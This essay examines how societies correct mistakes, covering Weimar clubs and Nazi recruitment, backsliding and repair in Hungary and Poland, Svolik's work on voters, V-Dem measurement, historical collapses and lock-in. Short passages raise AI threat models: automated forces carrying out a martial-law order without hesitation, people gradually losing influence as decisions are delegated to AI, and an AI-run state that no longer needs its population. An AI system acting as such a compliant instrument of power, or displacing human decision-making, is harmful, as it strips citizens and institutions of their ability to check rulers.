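Having more organizations does not necessarily make a society better at correcting its mistakes. Weimar Germany, the republic that Hitler destroyed in 1933, had unusually many clubs and associations. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) compares the number of these groups in 229 towns and cities with Nazi Party membership records.

The Nazi Party grew faster where there were more clubs per resident. An increase of one standard deviation in club density was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry. In towns with above-median club density, about 35 of every 1,000 residents joined the party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with about 28 in the other towns. The pattern held for chess, hiking and singing clubs as well as military ones. Club members who joined the party could recruit people who already knew and trusted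 them. The link between club density and party entry was strongest in the early years, when most Germans had never met a Nazi.

Towns with many nationalists might have had both more clubs and more Nazis. To account for this, Satyanath and colleagues looked at gymnastics and singing clubs in the 1860s, when German nationalism was mostly liberal. Towns that had more of these clubs also had more associations in the 1920s, and more of their residents joined the Nazis. This makes the clubs themselves a more likely cause, though the estimated effect falls by about half when towns are compared only with others in the same German state.

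The clubs seem to have mattered less where democratic government worked. Outside Prussia, club density was strongly linked to party entry in the unstable states but not in the more stable ones. The link was weak in Prussia, which had the same prime minister for almost all of 1919 to 1932. Its parliament couldn't remove a government without agreeing on a new one, and its officials cracked down on paramilitaries and, for long periods, stopped Hitler from speaking.

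Organizations help people act together, whatever their aims. A singing club can spread a lie about a minority as effectively as a warning about a corrupt official. Whether this helps a society correct itself depends partly on whether courts and governments can stop an organized group from destroying everyone else's ability to respond.

### Whether AI makes organizing easier

AI could make some parts of organizing easier by translating a leaflet into six languages, for example, or helping a volunteer find the overtime rules in a 90-page contract. This might let a small union do work that once required paid staff.

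Making an organization's work cheaper doesn't remove the collective action problem. In the factory example, if AI cut dues from $600 to $100, a worker deciding for herself would still pay $100 for a $2 raise. She may need a colleague to persuade her, which depends on a relationship that AI may not be able to replace.

Feigenbaum and colleagues cite a review that found campaign contact has minimal effects on how people vote. They suggest that unions have more influence because they have lasting ties to workers and their communities. If so, a million personalized messages may achieve less than a few hundred workplace representatives who have helped their colleagues before. A union could use AI to free those representatives from paperwork, or to replace them and save on salaries.

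The internet is the closest precedent for how AI might change organizing, and its effects were mixed. Chenoweth notes that the sharp rise in nonviolent uprisings began before the internet arrived, and that governments can use the internet to watch and entrap activists as easily as activists can use it to organize. An employer could likewise use AI to spot a union drive in workers' messages before the drive has enough members to protect itself.

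Sign-ups would be a poor measure of whether AI helps, because messages that take little effort to send can produce them. A better test would be to give AI tools to some organizers and not others, then count how many of each group's recruits still pay dues and attend meetings two years later.

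## Democratic backsliding: how correction mechanisms are dismantled

Unions, clubs and newspapers can correct a government only while the law protects them, and an elected government can change the law. Democratic backsliding occurs when elected rulers gradually weaken the institutions that constrain or can replace them.

Democratic backsliding happens when a party rewrites the rules so that it is less likely to lose or harder to stop. It takes years, and most steps are legal because rulers often change the law first, whereas in a coup soldiers or officials seize power suddenly and illegally. Backsliding also differs from policies that opponents merely dislike. A party that cuts taxes can lose the next election, and its successor can raise them again. Weak government is a separate problem too. If a court takes six years to hear a case because nobody has paid for enough judges, the state is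 failing, but no ruler is trying to escape the court's control.

The line between normal politics and backsliding isn't always clear. Appointing sympathetic judges to vacant seats is normal in many democracies, but creating new seats for them is closer to backsliding, even if parliament has the legal power to do it.

### Three checks that protect each other

Voters can replace their rulers at elections, and courts and parliament can block what rulers do in between. The media and civil society groups, such as unions and human rights organizations, tell the public what is going on. This scrutiny also depends on officials who can publish bad news, so the firing of the US statistics chief weakened it.

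Rulers weaken some of these checks more often than others. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, tracks democracy around the world. Its annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025. Government censorship of the media had worsened in 32 of them and repression of civil society in 30, while elections had become less free and fair in 20. A country can therefore hold fair elections for some time after the other checks have begun to fail.

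Weakening one check makes the next one cheaper to weaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government could gain 4 percentage points at the next election by redrawing the districts. An independent court would strike down the new map four times out of five, and news coverage of the attempt would cost the government 2 points either way. On average, the plan would change its result by

$$0.2 \times 4 - 2 = -1.2$$

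points, so it leaves the districts alone. If it first fills the court with allies who would strike down the map only one time in ten, the same plan gains 1.6 points. If friendly businessmen then buy the main news outlets, and coverage costs only half a point, it gains 3.1. The government hasn't become any more ambitious, but the plan now pays.

### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote in April 2010 and just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution on its own. That autumn the Constitutional Court struck down a tax law, and parliament responded by taking away most of the court's power to review taxes and budgets. Fidesz also enlarged the court and changed the nomination rules so that it could choose judges without the opposition.

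In 2011 Fidesz passed a new constitution and lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out hundreds of them. The European Union's highest court found the lower retirement age unlawful in 2012. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the government lifted the age limit so that five Constitutional Court judges it preferred could stay. The two changes were contradictory retirement policies, but both gave the government friendlier judges. Another law ended the term of Supreme Court president András Baka, who had criticized the changes to the judiciary. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Hungary had violated his rights.

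With fewer obstacles in the courts, Fidesz rewrote the electoral rules. A new law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts and favored parties that won districts by large margins. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 percent of the vote.

The media changed more gradually, mostly through purchases. Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie* (2026) cites a Reporters Without Borders estimate that government allies bought enough outlets to give Fidesz control of about 80 percent of the media market's resources. In 2020 the editor of Index, the main independent news site, lost his job a month after warning of political interference. Opposition parties got only five minutes of airtime before elections. From 2022 Orbán often ruled by decree under a state of emergency declared after Russia invaded Ukraine.

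Orbán rejected the charge that he was undermining democracy and said voters had given him a mandate. Fidesz was popular, and nobody can say exactly how many of its later victories it owed to the new rules. But V-Dem's experts rated Hungary a liberal democracy when Orbán took office and have rated it an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning its multiparty elections weren't free and fair enough to count as democratic. Hungary's score fell by 0.451 points on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, the largest fall among the 44 countries.

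### The April 2026 election

After 16 years of damage to the other checks, Hungarian voters could still replace their government, and they voted Fidesz out on April 12, 2026. *Elections in Hungary* (Gizińska, 2026) reported that, with nearly all the votes counted, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, had 53 percent and the Fidesz alliance 38 percent. Orbán conceded, and Tisza finished with 141 seats to the Fidesz alliance's 52, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*.

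Orbán's electoral rules increased the size of his defeat. Tisza's 53 percent of the vote would have given it about 106 seats under strict proportionality, far fewer than the 133 it needed to change the constitution. The rules had favored Fidesz when it was the largest party, and they now gave Tisza the power to dismantle the system Fidesz had built. If Tisza had won by two or three points, it would probably have had to govern with Orbán's constitution, president and judges still in place.

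Tisza used that power quickly. Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that on July 13, parliament approved a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, and set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed the court's president, Péter Polt. It also limited members of parliament to 12 years in office. The Constitutional Court regained its power to review budget laws, according to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026).

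Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes this as beating Orbán's system with its own weapons, and some of the similarities are uncomfortable. The government allowed five days for public comment on the amendment. Human Rights Watch compared the new age limit to the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011, and noted that the constitution already provided for impeaching a president. But the Constitutional Court, still led by Polt, would have conducted the impeachment. The new government therefore had to choose between a fair procedure before a court it didn't trust and a quick one with too few safeguards.

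Mediafax's *Ungaria* reports that Sulyok signed the amendment because it was formally lawful, but warned that removing officials this way set a harmful precedent. Fidesz, which had itself removed many officials, told the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, that the amendment had ended five constitutional judges' terms early and permanently barred former members of parliament from running again (Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026)). The complaint about term limits is serious, even though Fidesz has an obvious interest in making it. Because Tisza is a new party, a 12-year limit disqualifies few of its candidates but several of its rivals' best-known politicians.

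Later evidence is mixed. The country's new president is András Baka, the judge whose term Fidesz had cut short. The Constitutional Court elected Pál Sonnevend as its president on November 2, and he has made restoring trust in the court a priority (Gábor, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új elnökét*, 2026). A month later, the government was rewriting a law on protecting public assets because the court had ruled against it. Magyar disputed the court's reasoning but said he would follow the decision (Portfolio, *Magyar Péter bejelentette*, 2026). The same week, however, the government proposed a bill that would end the terms of the competition authority's leaders early (Portfolio, *Tisza-kormány*, 2026).

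It is too early to say that Hungary has recovered. Magyar plans to hold a referendum on a new constitution in 2027, and the public can comment on how to draft it until January 15, according to *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution*, by the Russian state news agency TASS. He has also announced a change to the electoral system. If the new electoral rules make it easier for Tisza to lose, that would be better evidence of repair than removing Orbán's appointees, however many are removed.

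### Poland's slower repair

Poland shows what can happen when a new government lacks such a majority. The Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its allies and gave parliament control over most appointments to the council that nominates judges. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with enough votes to pass ordinary laws, but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto.

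President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, remained in office until August 2025 and blocked the coalition's main judicial reforms. The party's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the election to succeed him. More than 2,000 judges had been appointed or promoted through the changed council. Treating all those appointments as invalid might lead people to question the judgments in many divorces, inheritances and criminal cases, but accepting them all would let Law and Justice keep much of what it had gained by changing the rules.

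V-Dem nevertheless counts Poland among the countries recovering from an earlier decline. A change of government can quickly end pressure on journalists and opponents, but the old government's appointees stay in office for years. The Polish coalition's repairs are slow partly because it lacks the power to speed them up, while critics say Hungary's new government has used such power too freely.

### South Korea's night of martial law

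On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get in while crowds gathered outside. Within about three hours, all 190 members present had voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Parliament impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

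This was an elected leader's attempt to seize more power all at once, so it was closer to a coup than to backsliding. The suddenness helped his opponents, because everyone saw the same violation on the same night and lawmakers knew that one vote could end it. Hungarians in 2011, by contrast, would have had to decide whether a new retirement age for judges was worth a protest, and then decide again about the next law.

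Yoon also faced checks that were still working. The opposition controlled parliament, television showed the soldiers arriving, and the court was independent enough to remove him. The court said martial law had ended quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively. An automated force might have carried out its orders without delay, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

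### Why voters tolerate violations by their own side

Voters could stop backsliding by punishing any politician who weakens checks on their power, but the political scientist Milan Svolik explains why they often don't. A voter may value democracy but also care about taxes, abortion or immigration. If her own party's leader attacks the courts, she can punish him only by helping a party whose policies she opposes. The further apart the parties are, the more she sacrifices by doing this, so polarization makes it easier for leaders to break the rules.

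In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters punish undemocratic candidates. They asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings made by judges from the other party. These candidates lost about 12 percent of their vote share on average. When parties and policies were combined as they usually are in real elections, the loss was only about 3.5 percent.

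People may choose differently in a real election than they do between invented candidates on a screen, and a loss of 3.5 percent could still decide a close race. But a politician with a safe lead has little reason to fear that loss, and may win back more by changing the rules.

Svolik's account is consistent with backsliding rulers losing power, even when few voters make democracy their priority. People who won't switch parties over an attack on the courts may still do so over prices or corruption, and their votes can remove a ruler if elections are still fair enough.

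### Measuring the decline

V-Dem relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, who rate their countries on questions such as how often the government censors the media. A statistical model combines their ratings, adjusts for how strict each expert tends to be, and calculates a margin of error. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines measures of the quality of elections, civil liberties, and the strength of courts and parliament.

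In 2025, 18 countries were becoming more democratic and 44 less democratic, the latter down from a record 50 in 2021. Some countries, such as Russia and Turkey, left the second group because they had become stable autocracies. Once a decline begins, democracy is more likely to break down than to survive. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and only 13 still are.

The size of the global decline depends heavily on whether countries are weighted by population. The average country's score has fallen by 10 percent since 2012, to about its 1995 level. The population-weighted average has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, to its 1978 level, but it depends much more on a few very large countries, such as India.

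Andrew Little and Anne Meng question whether democracy has declined globally. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at evidence that requires less judgment than expert ratings, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggest that news about backsliding may have made experts more pessimistic, so that a country could get a lower rating in 2020 than it would have in 2005 for the same behavior. They accept that democracy has declined in some countries.

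Researchers who work with V-Dem replied that they found little evidence of such a shift, and that simple counts miss subtler damage. In Hungary, for example, Orbán's defeat counts as a healthy change of government, even though his opponents had to win with most of the country's media against them. However, a count of changes in government isn't affected by raters becoming gloomier, so the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence is a good reason to doubt precise global claims. The evidence of backsliding in Hungary doesn't depend on expert ratings, since anyone can check the laws, court rulings and seat counts.

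### How often countries recover

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) studied how often declines in democracy are reversed. They count a reversal, which they later renamed a U-turn, when a substantial improvement follows within five years of the end of a substantial decline. The time limit is meant to ensure that the improvement is a reaction to the decline. For example, Ghana became more democratic from 1992, but they don't count this as a reversal of the 1981 coup, because the new regime had ruled for a decade and reshaped the country's institutions.

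The results changed somewhat between this working paper and the published article, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025):

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Declines since 1900 that reversed | 48% | 52% |
| Declines in the last 30 years that reversed | 70% | 73% |
| Reversals that restored or improved on the earlier level | 93% | 90% |

These encouraging figures don't mean that half of all lost democracies come back, because many reversals begin in autocracies that become harsher and then return to their earlier, still undemocratic level. A V-Dem Institute brief finds that 46 percent of declines that began in democracies since 1900 reversed after democracy broke down, on average within five years of the start of the decline. Hungary's voters took more than three times as long to remove Orbán.

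Recovery may also be temporary. Other researchers studied countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, and found that nearly 90 percent failed to sustain their restored level of democracy for even five years. Repressive laws can outlast the rulers who wrote them, and the next government may find them useful. The five-year finding is compatible with the earlier one, which measures how much democracy countries regain, not how long they keep it.

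Some well-known democratic recoveries have already weakened or ended. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists eight countries that earlier V-Dem research held up as examples of recovery: Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. By V-Dem's 2026 report, Slovenia and Moldova were declining again, Zambia was backsliding, and the recoveries in Ecuador and the Maldives had ended. South Korea had declined again and was close to a second reversal. Democracy can evidently return more than once, but any one recovery may not last.

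### Deliberate damage and unintended loss

Backsliding is the best-documented case of second-order feedback. For local news, trust and unions, researchers have found only parts of such a loop, but in Hungary the whole loop is on the public record. Fidesz used its majority to weaken the courts, then passed electoral rules that helped it keep that majority. Hungary also shows that a reinforcing loop can be reversed even after 16 years, at least while voters keep one working check.

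People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. Hungarians who wanted to restore their courts' independence knew which party to vote against. But if thousands of banks, ministries and newsrooms each hand over a few more decisions to AI to save money, no single election can remove those responsible, and many of them may have acted reasonably. Journalists might have no equivalent of a packed court or a rigged law to expose.

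Lost influence could also be easier to restore when nobody planned to take it away. Orbán's allies had strong reasons to defend their positions, whereas a manager who has delegated too much to AI may be glad to be told. But companies that profit from the delegation would probably resist losing that business, even if they never meant to weaken anyone's influence.

Hungary also had a record of what it had lost. Its new parliament could restore the Constitutional Court's power over budgets because the court had held that power before 2010, and many of the judges and lawyers who remembered how it worked were still alive. A country that gradually stopped making certain decisions itself might have no old law to restore, and after a generation it might have few people who had ever made those decisions.

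## Societies that acted too late, and societies that acted in time

Hungary's voters took 16 years to remove the government that had weakened their courts. Other societies have had centuries to respond to slow problems, such as a shrinking forest or a changing climate. Their histories can show how responses fail, but finding out why a society didn't save itself is much harder than establishing that it ended.

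### Four ways to fail

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), the geographer Jared Diamond divides bad group decisions into four kinds. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail.

A village that is slowly ruining its soil may not anticipate the damage if nobody has farmed there before. The villagers may not notice it either, because, as Diamond points out, soil nutrients are invisible and people have only recently been able to measure them. If they do notice, each family may still keep too many sheep, since its neighbors' sheep will eat whatever grass it leaves. Diamond describes this as the tragedy of the commons. Even if the whole village works together to build terraces, too little soil may be left.

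A society that fails to anticipate or perceive a problem has reasoned badly. If it sees the problem but doesn't try to solve it, people may have been unable to coordinate, or they may have preferred to take the risk. A failed attempt is the hardest to interpret, because the society may have become less capable, or the threat may have been more than it could ever have handled.

Reasonable doubt can also look like failure in hindsight. In the same talk, published by the online magazine Edge, Diamond criticized Tasmania's government for debating and delaying until 2002 before committing a million dollars to eliminate foxes. The eradication program ran for more than a decade without catching a live fox, and some scientists later argued that Tasmania had never had an established fox population.

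Finding out what causes societies to collapse requires comparing those that collapsed with similar ones that survived. Even if every collapsed society had selfish chiefs, the surviving ones may have had them too. Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) includes some successes, but four of the book's five historical collapses happened in small, isolated communities, as Kemp notes in *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

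### Tainter's account: solutions that become too expensive

While Diamond asks why societies don't solve their problems, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter thinks that solving one problem after another can get them into trouble. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, laws and specialists, which takes resources to maintain. In an extract from his work published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Tainter argues that after a certain point, each addition brings less benefit for the resources it uses.

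Tainter argues that a resilient society needs problem-solving capacity in reserve, and that growing complexity uses it up. In an invented example, a kingdom hires 100 officials to run its granaries. They eat 100 tons of grain a year and save 1,000 tons from rot and theft. A second hundred save another 300 tons, and a third hundred save only 80, which is less than they eat. Each group dealt with a real problem, but the third leaves the kingdom with less grain to spare when an enemy invades.

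His best-known example is Rome. Third-century emperors paid for larger armies partly by putting less silver in the coins. The main silver coin had been almost pure under Augustus, but by about 270 it was less than 5 percent silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and bureaucracy again and taxed farmers heavily to pay for them.

Decline isn't inevitable in this account. Tainter (1996) says in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that such systems can continue if they find more energy, as industrial countries did with coal and oil. He also describes how the Byzantine Empire, after losing much of its territory in the seventh century, survived by simplifying its government and supporting soldiers with land instead of wages. The theory's weakness is that nobody has a good measure of a whole society's complexity or the returns on it, so a historian who knows that Rome fell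 can easily conclude that the returns had become too low.

### Norse Greenland: adaptation that wasn't enough

Norse farmers settled in southern Greenland around 985 and stayed for more than 400 years, though they probably never numbered more than about 3,000. They abandoned the smaller of their two settlements in the 14th century. The last written record from the larger one concerns a wedding in 1408, and its farms were probably empty by about 1450.

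The bones of the Greenland Norse suggest that they changed more than Diamond allows in *Collapse*, where he describes them as clinging to cattle and churches and refusing to learn from their Inuit neighbors. Carbon in a skeleton shows roughly how much of a person's food came from the sea. *Change of Diet of the Greenland Vikings* (Arneborg et al., 1999) found that this share rose from about 20 percent among early settlers to as much as 80 percent near the end of the settlement, as the farmers turned to hunting seals.

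The Norse Greenlanders also hunted walruses and traded the ivory for goods such as iron. In *Ecological globalisation, serial depletion and the medieval trade of walrus rostra* (2020), Barrett and colleagues examined pieces of walrus skull that reached Europe with the tusks. The later pieces tended to come from smaller animals, caught farther north. This suggests that hunters had depleted the nearer herds and were making longer, more dangerous voyages for less ivory. Demand may also have fallen, because Europeans could buy elephant ivory and the plague reached Norway, Greenland's main trading partner, in 1349.

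The climate grew worse for farming, though researchers disagree about how. Many blame the cold, but *Prolonged drying trend coincident with the demise of Norse settlement in southern Greenland* (Zhao et al., 2022) reports little change in temperature, based on sediment from a lake near the larger settlement. The sediment did show a long drying trend, which would have reduced the hay for winter. One lake can't represent the whole region, and the sea ice that threatened ships depended on conditions elsewhere.

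The Norse noticed that farming was failing and adapted extensively. Dugmore and colleagues argue in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (2012) that the adaptation itself left them exposed. Catching migrating seals took many people and boats working together, so a bad storm or the departure of a few families could weaken the hunt for everyone. Diamond's criticism still has some merit, since archaeologists have found little sign that the Norse adopted Inuit harpoons or kayaks. Nobody knows whether these tools would have saved a settlement that was also losing its trade.

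### Rapa Nui: explaining a collapse that may not have happened

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the most famous supposed case of a society destroying itself. In this story, some 15,000 people cut down the island's trees to support their growing population and their practice of building giant statues. Famine, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s, and only 10 to 20 percent of the population survived.

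*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the supposed collapse happened, using DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These islanders probably lived after the supposed collapse but were born before the slave raids and epidemics of the 1860s. If only a few people survive a disaster, their descendants inherit DNA from a small group of ancestors, so they share more of it than they otherwise would. The researchers simulated many possible population histories and compared the resulting patterns with the real genomes.

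The genomes best matched a small population that kept growing slowly after people first settled the island. They didn't fit any history in which half or more of the islanders died in the 1600s. A smaller loss remains possible, and the method can't estimate how many people lived there. But slow growth from a small start could have produced the roughly 3,000 people suggested by early European records.

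The population did collapse later. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders in the 1860s, and smallpox then helped reduce their number to about 110. In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Moreno-Mayar says he thinks the story of ecological suicide was part of a colonial narrative about people who supposedly couldn't manage their own resources.

The genomes can't show how badly people damaged the island's environment, but trees did disappear, probably because of both the settlers and the rats they brought. Without wood for large canoes, the islanders eventually gave up long voyages and could no longer leave or fetch help. They apparently coped without this important ability until the raiders came. The collapse probably never happened, so Rapa Nui is poor evidence about which of Diamond's four failures is the most dangerous.

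### Whether states weaken with age

Large datasets avoid the problem of picking a few famous cases. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age.

If age made no difference, a group of 100 new states might lose a fifth of its remaining members every 50 years, leaving 80, then 64, then 51. If states weakened with age, the group might lose a tenth of its remaining members in the first period, a fifth in the second and three-tenths in the third, leaving 90, 72 and 50. About half survive 150 years either way, so researchers have to look at the risk at each age, rather than the average risk, to distinguish the two patterns.

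The main dataset, MOROS, covered 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and 1800. Their risk of ending rose steeply over about their first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a separate database of 291 societies gave a similar result. However, *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's risk of collapse didn't depend on its age. Its sample of about 40 empires may have been too small to show the pattern found in the larger one.

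Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may become less resilient through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that extract wealth from the population, but they don't test these causes against each other. Timothy Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

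Another possible cause is competition within the elite. In the computer model described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, the population grows until there are too few elite positions, which takes around 200 years for most states. But only 30 percent of the states in the model collapse this way, and neighboring states annex the rest. A state can therefore end because it is next to a stronger one, even if its own institutions work as well as ever.

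A state can end without collapsing. The end dates in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) include Rome's change from republic to empire and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. A new dynasty might keep the old tax offices, granaries and judges. The records may also leave out states that lasted only a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were.

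The study left out modern states, partly because most still exist. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that modern technology and trade may have a stabilizing effect, so the curve can't be used to predict how much longer a 250-year-old country will last.

### Inequality, and collapses that helped people

Kemp, who helped with the study of aging states, blames concentrated power. He calls a society a "Goliath" when some people in it dominate others to control energy and labor. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he says that power tends to produce more power, so a settlement that starts out fairly equal becomes more unequal until it is unstable.

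In Kemp's account, this reinforcing loop eventually destroys itself. In Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi where priests held power and practiced human sacrifice, half the population left within about 50 years of the first signs of instability. This was a serious problem for rulers who depended on farmers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it wouldn't be a problem for a state run by AI.

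Kemp also argues that collapse often improved ordinary people's lives. An inscription in a provincial governor's tomb from the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, around 2100 BC, describes people so hungry that they ate their children. But archaeologists have found little evidence of mass starvation, and the graves of ordinary people became richer. Officials and scribes, who had the most to lose from collapse, wrote most of the surviving records.

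His modern example is Somalia, where the government fell in 1991. A decade later, infant mortality was 24 percent lower and extreme poverty had dropped by almost 20 percent. These before-and-after figures don't show everything that happened in between, including a famine that killed more than 200,000 people by most estimates. School enrollment and adult literacy also fell, mainly because foreign donors stopped funding education. So people can be better off in many ways while losing some skills they would need to deal with a later problem.

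A society can keep its capacity to respond even when its state collapses. Greece lost its writing system when its Bronze Age palaces fell, and a review of Kemp's book in The Tyee (2025) points out that losing writing means losing control of information. Villagers had never been able to read the palace records, so they lost much less than the king did.

### How Japan kept its forests

Japan came close to running out of timber in the 1600s. Long civil wars had ended, and its rulers were building castles, temples and fast-growing wooden cities. In 1657 a fire destroyed much of Edo, now Tokyo, and rebuilding it took a huge amount of wood. By about 1700, loggers had cleared most of the old forest they could reach on the three main islands.

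The historian Conrad Totman describes Japan's response to deforestation in *The Green Archipelago* (1989). The Tokugawa shoguns and regional lords first restricted logging. Guards patrolled the forests, officials checked timber on the rivers, and rules limited the kinds of wood that people of each rank could use. Over the following century, landowners and villagers also learned to plant trees on a large scale, helped by printed farming manuals and by contracts that let them share the profits decades later.

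Japan acted late, but it had several advantages. A logged hillside can recover if its soil survives, and Japan's wet climate helped. Peace gave the rulers time and authority to enforce the rules, and they expected their heirs to inherit the forests. Population growth also slowed after about 1720, and people relied more on fish and on goods from Hokkaido, the Ainu homeland to the north. So forestry alone didn't solve the shortage, and some of the burden fell on villagers who lost access to wood. But the response was an example of balancing feedback, because it grew stronger for more than a century as the problem got worse.

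### Thirteen years for ozone, a century for asbestos

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station, where they had measured it since the 1950s, had fallen sharply each spring. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

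Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had fully established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty at first required countries only to halve CFC production over about a decade, but it also required regular scientific reviews, and governments soon agreed to a full phaseout. A fund helped poorer countries comply. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

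The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) starts its history of asbestos in 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was harming workers. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined. Britain then required dust controls in some factories, but didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year there, because the diseases can take decades to appear.

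Britain therefore saw the danger and tried to reduce it, but its remedy was much too weak. Diamond's list of four failures doesn't distinguish a serious attempt from a token one.

CFCs were easier to control than asbestos for several reasons. A few large companies made most of them, and some could expect to profit from substitutes. Everyone needed the ozone layer, including voters and politicians, while the first victims of asbestos were factory workers with little influence. Anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone, whereas asbestos companies held much of the evidence about their own workers' health. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to another company's lawyer that the less said about asbestos, the better off they would be, and the public didn't learn of the letter until the 1970s.

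### Cases in which capacity itself declined

A society can lose to a threat it could never have handled. To show that its capacity had declined, historians need evidence that it could no longer deal with problems it had dealt with before, and few cases provide that evidence.

The best measurements come from the Pueblo farming societies of what is now the southwestern United States. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) compared yearly records of construction and climate over eight centuries. They found that resilience had fallen before four of five major social transformations, which suggests that such changes may give warning. However, construction is an indirect measure and can't show whether people had lost trust, leadership or the wish to stay.

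The evidence from the other cases is weaker. In Greenland, each departing family left fewer people for the seal hunt, which could have started a second-order loop, but nobody recorded who left or when. Rome fits Tainter's theory, though its neighbors also became stronger.

Some companies that profited from asbestos weakened society's response to it by hiding evidence of the harm. The 1930 study also understated the harm because it examined people who were still working and so missed those who had become too sick to continue. But during the same decades, doctors got better at tracing diseases to their causes, and lawyers eventually forced companies to open their files. The ban came once these parts of society's capacity to correct the problem had improved enough.

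*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* found that ancient populations that had been through more downturns coped better with later ones. The researchers suggest that survivors learned more about their land and built stronger ties with neighboring groups. People can learn this way only if they notice the crisis and enough of them survive to pass on the lessons.

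## Lock-in: how reversible choices become irreversible in practice

Lock-in occurs when a choice persists because abandoning it has become too expensive or disruptive, even if a better option exists. Britain passed a law banning new use of asbestos, but much of what builders had already installed is still in the country's schools, hospitals and homes. Getting rid of it would mean stripping it safely out of hundreds of thousands of buildings. A society can therefore stop making a choice and still be unwilling to pay what it would cost to undo it.

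### How reasonable choices can trap people

Lock-in often begins with increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist Brian Arthur gave the standard example. In Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, people choose one at a time between two technologies, and each person's payoff depends on how many others have already chosen the same one. These are some of the payoffs, as reproduced by Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) in *Path Dependence*:

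| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 34 |

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so she picks A. The next person would get slightly more than 10 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has tried it. Everyone after that has even more reason to choose A. Each person makes the best choice available to her, but if payoffs rise evenly between the entries in the table, the first 100 people get 1,495 in total, when they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

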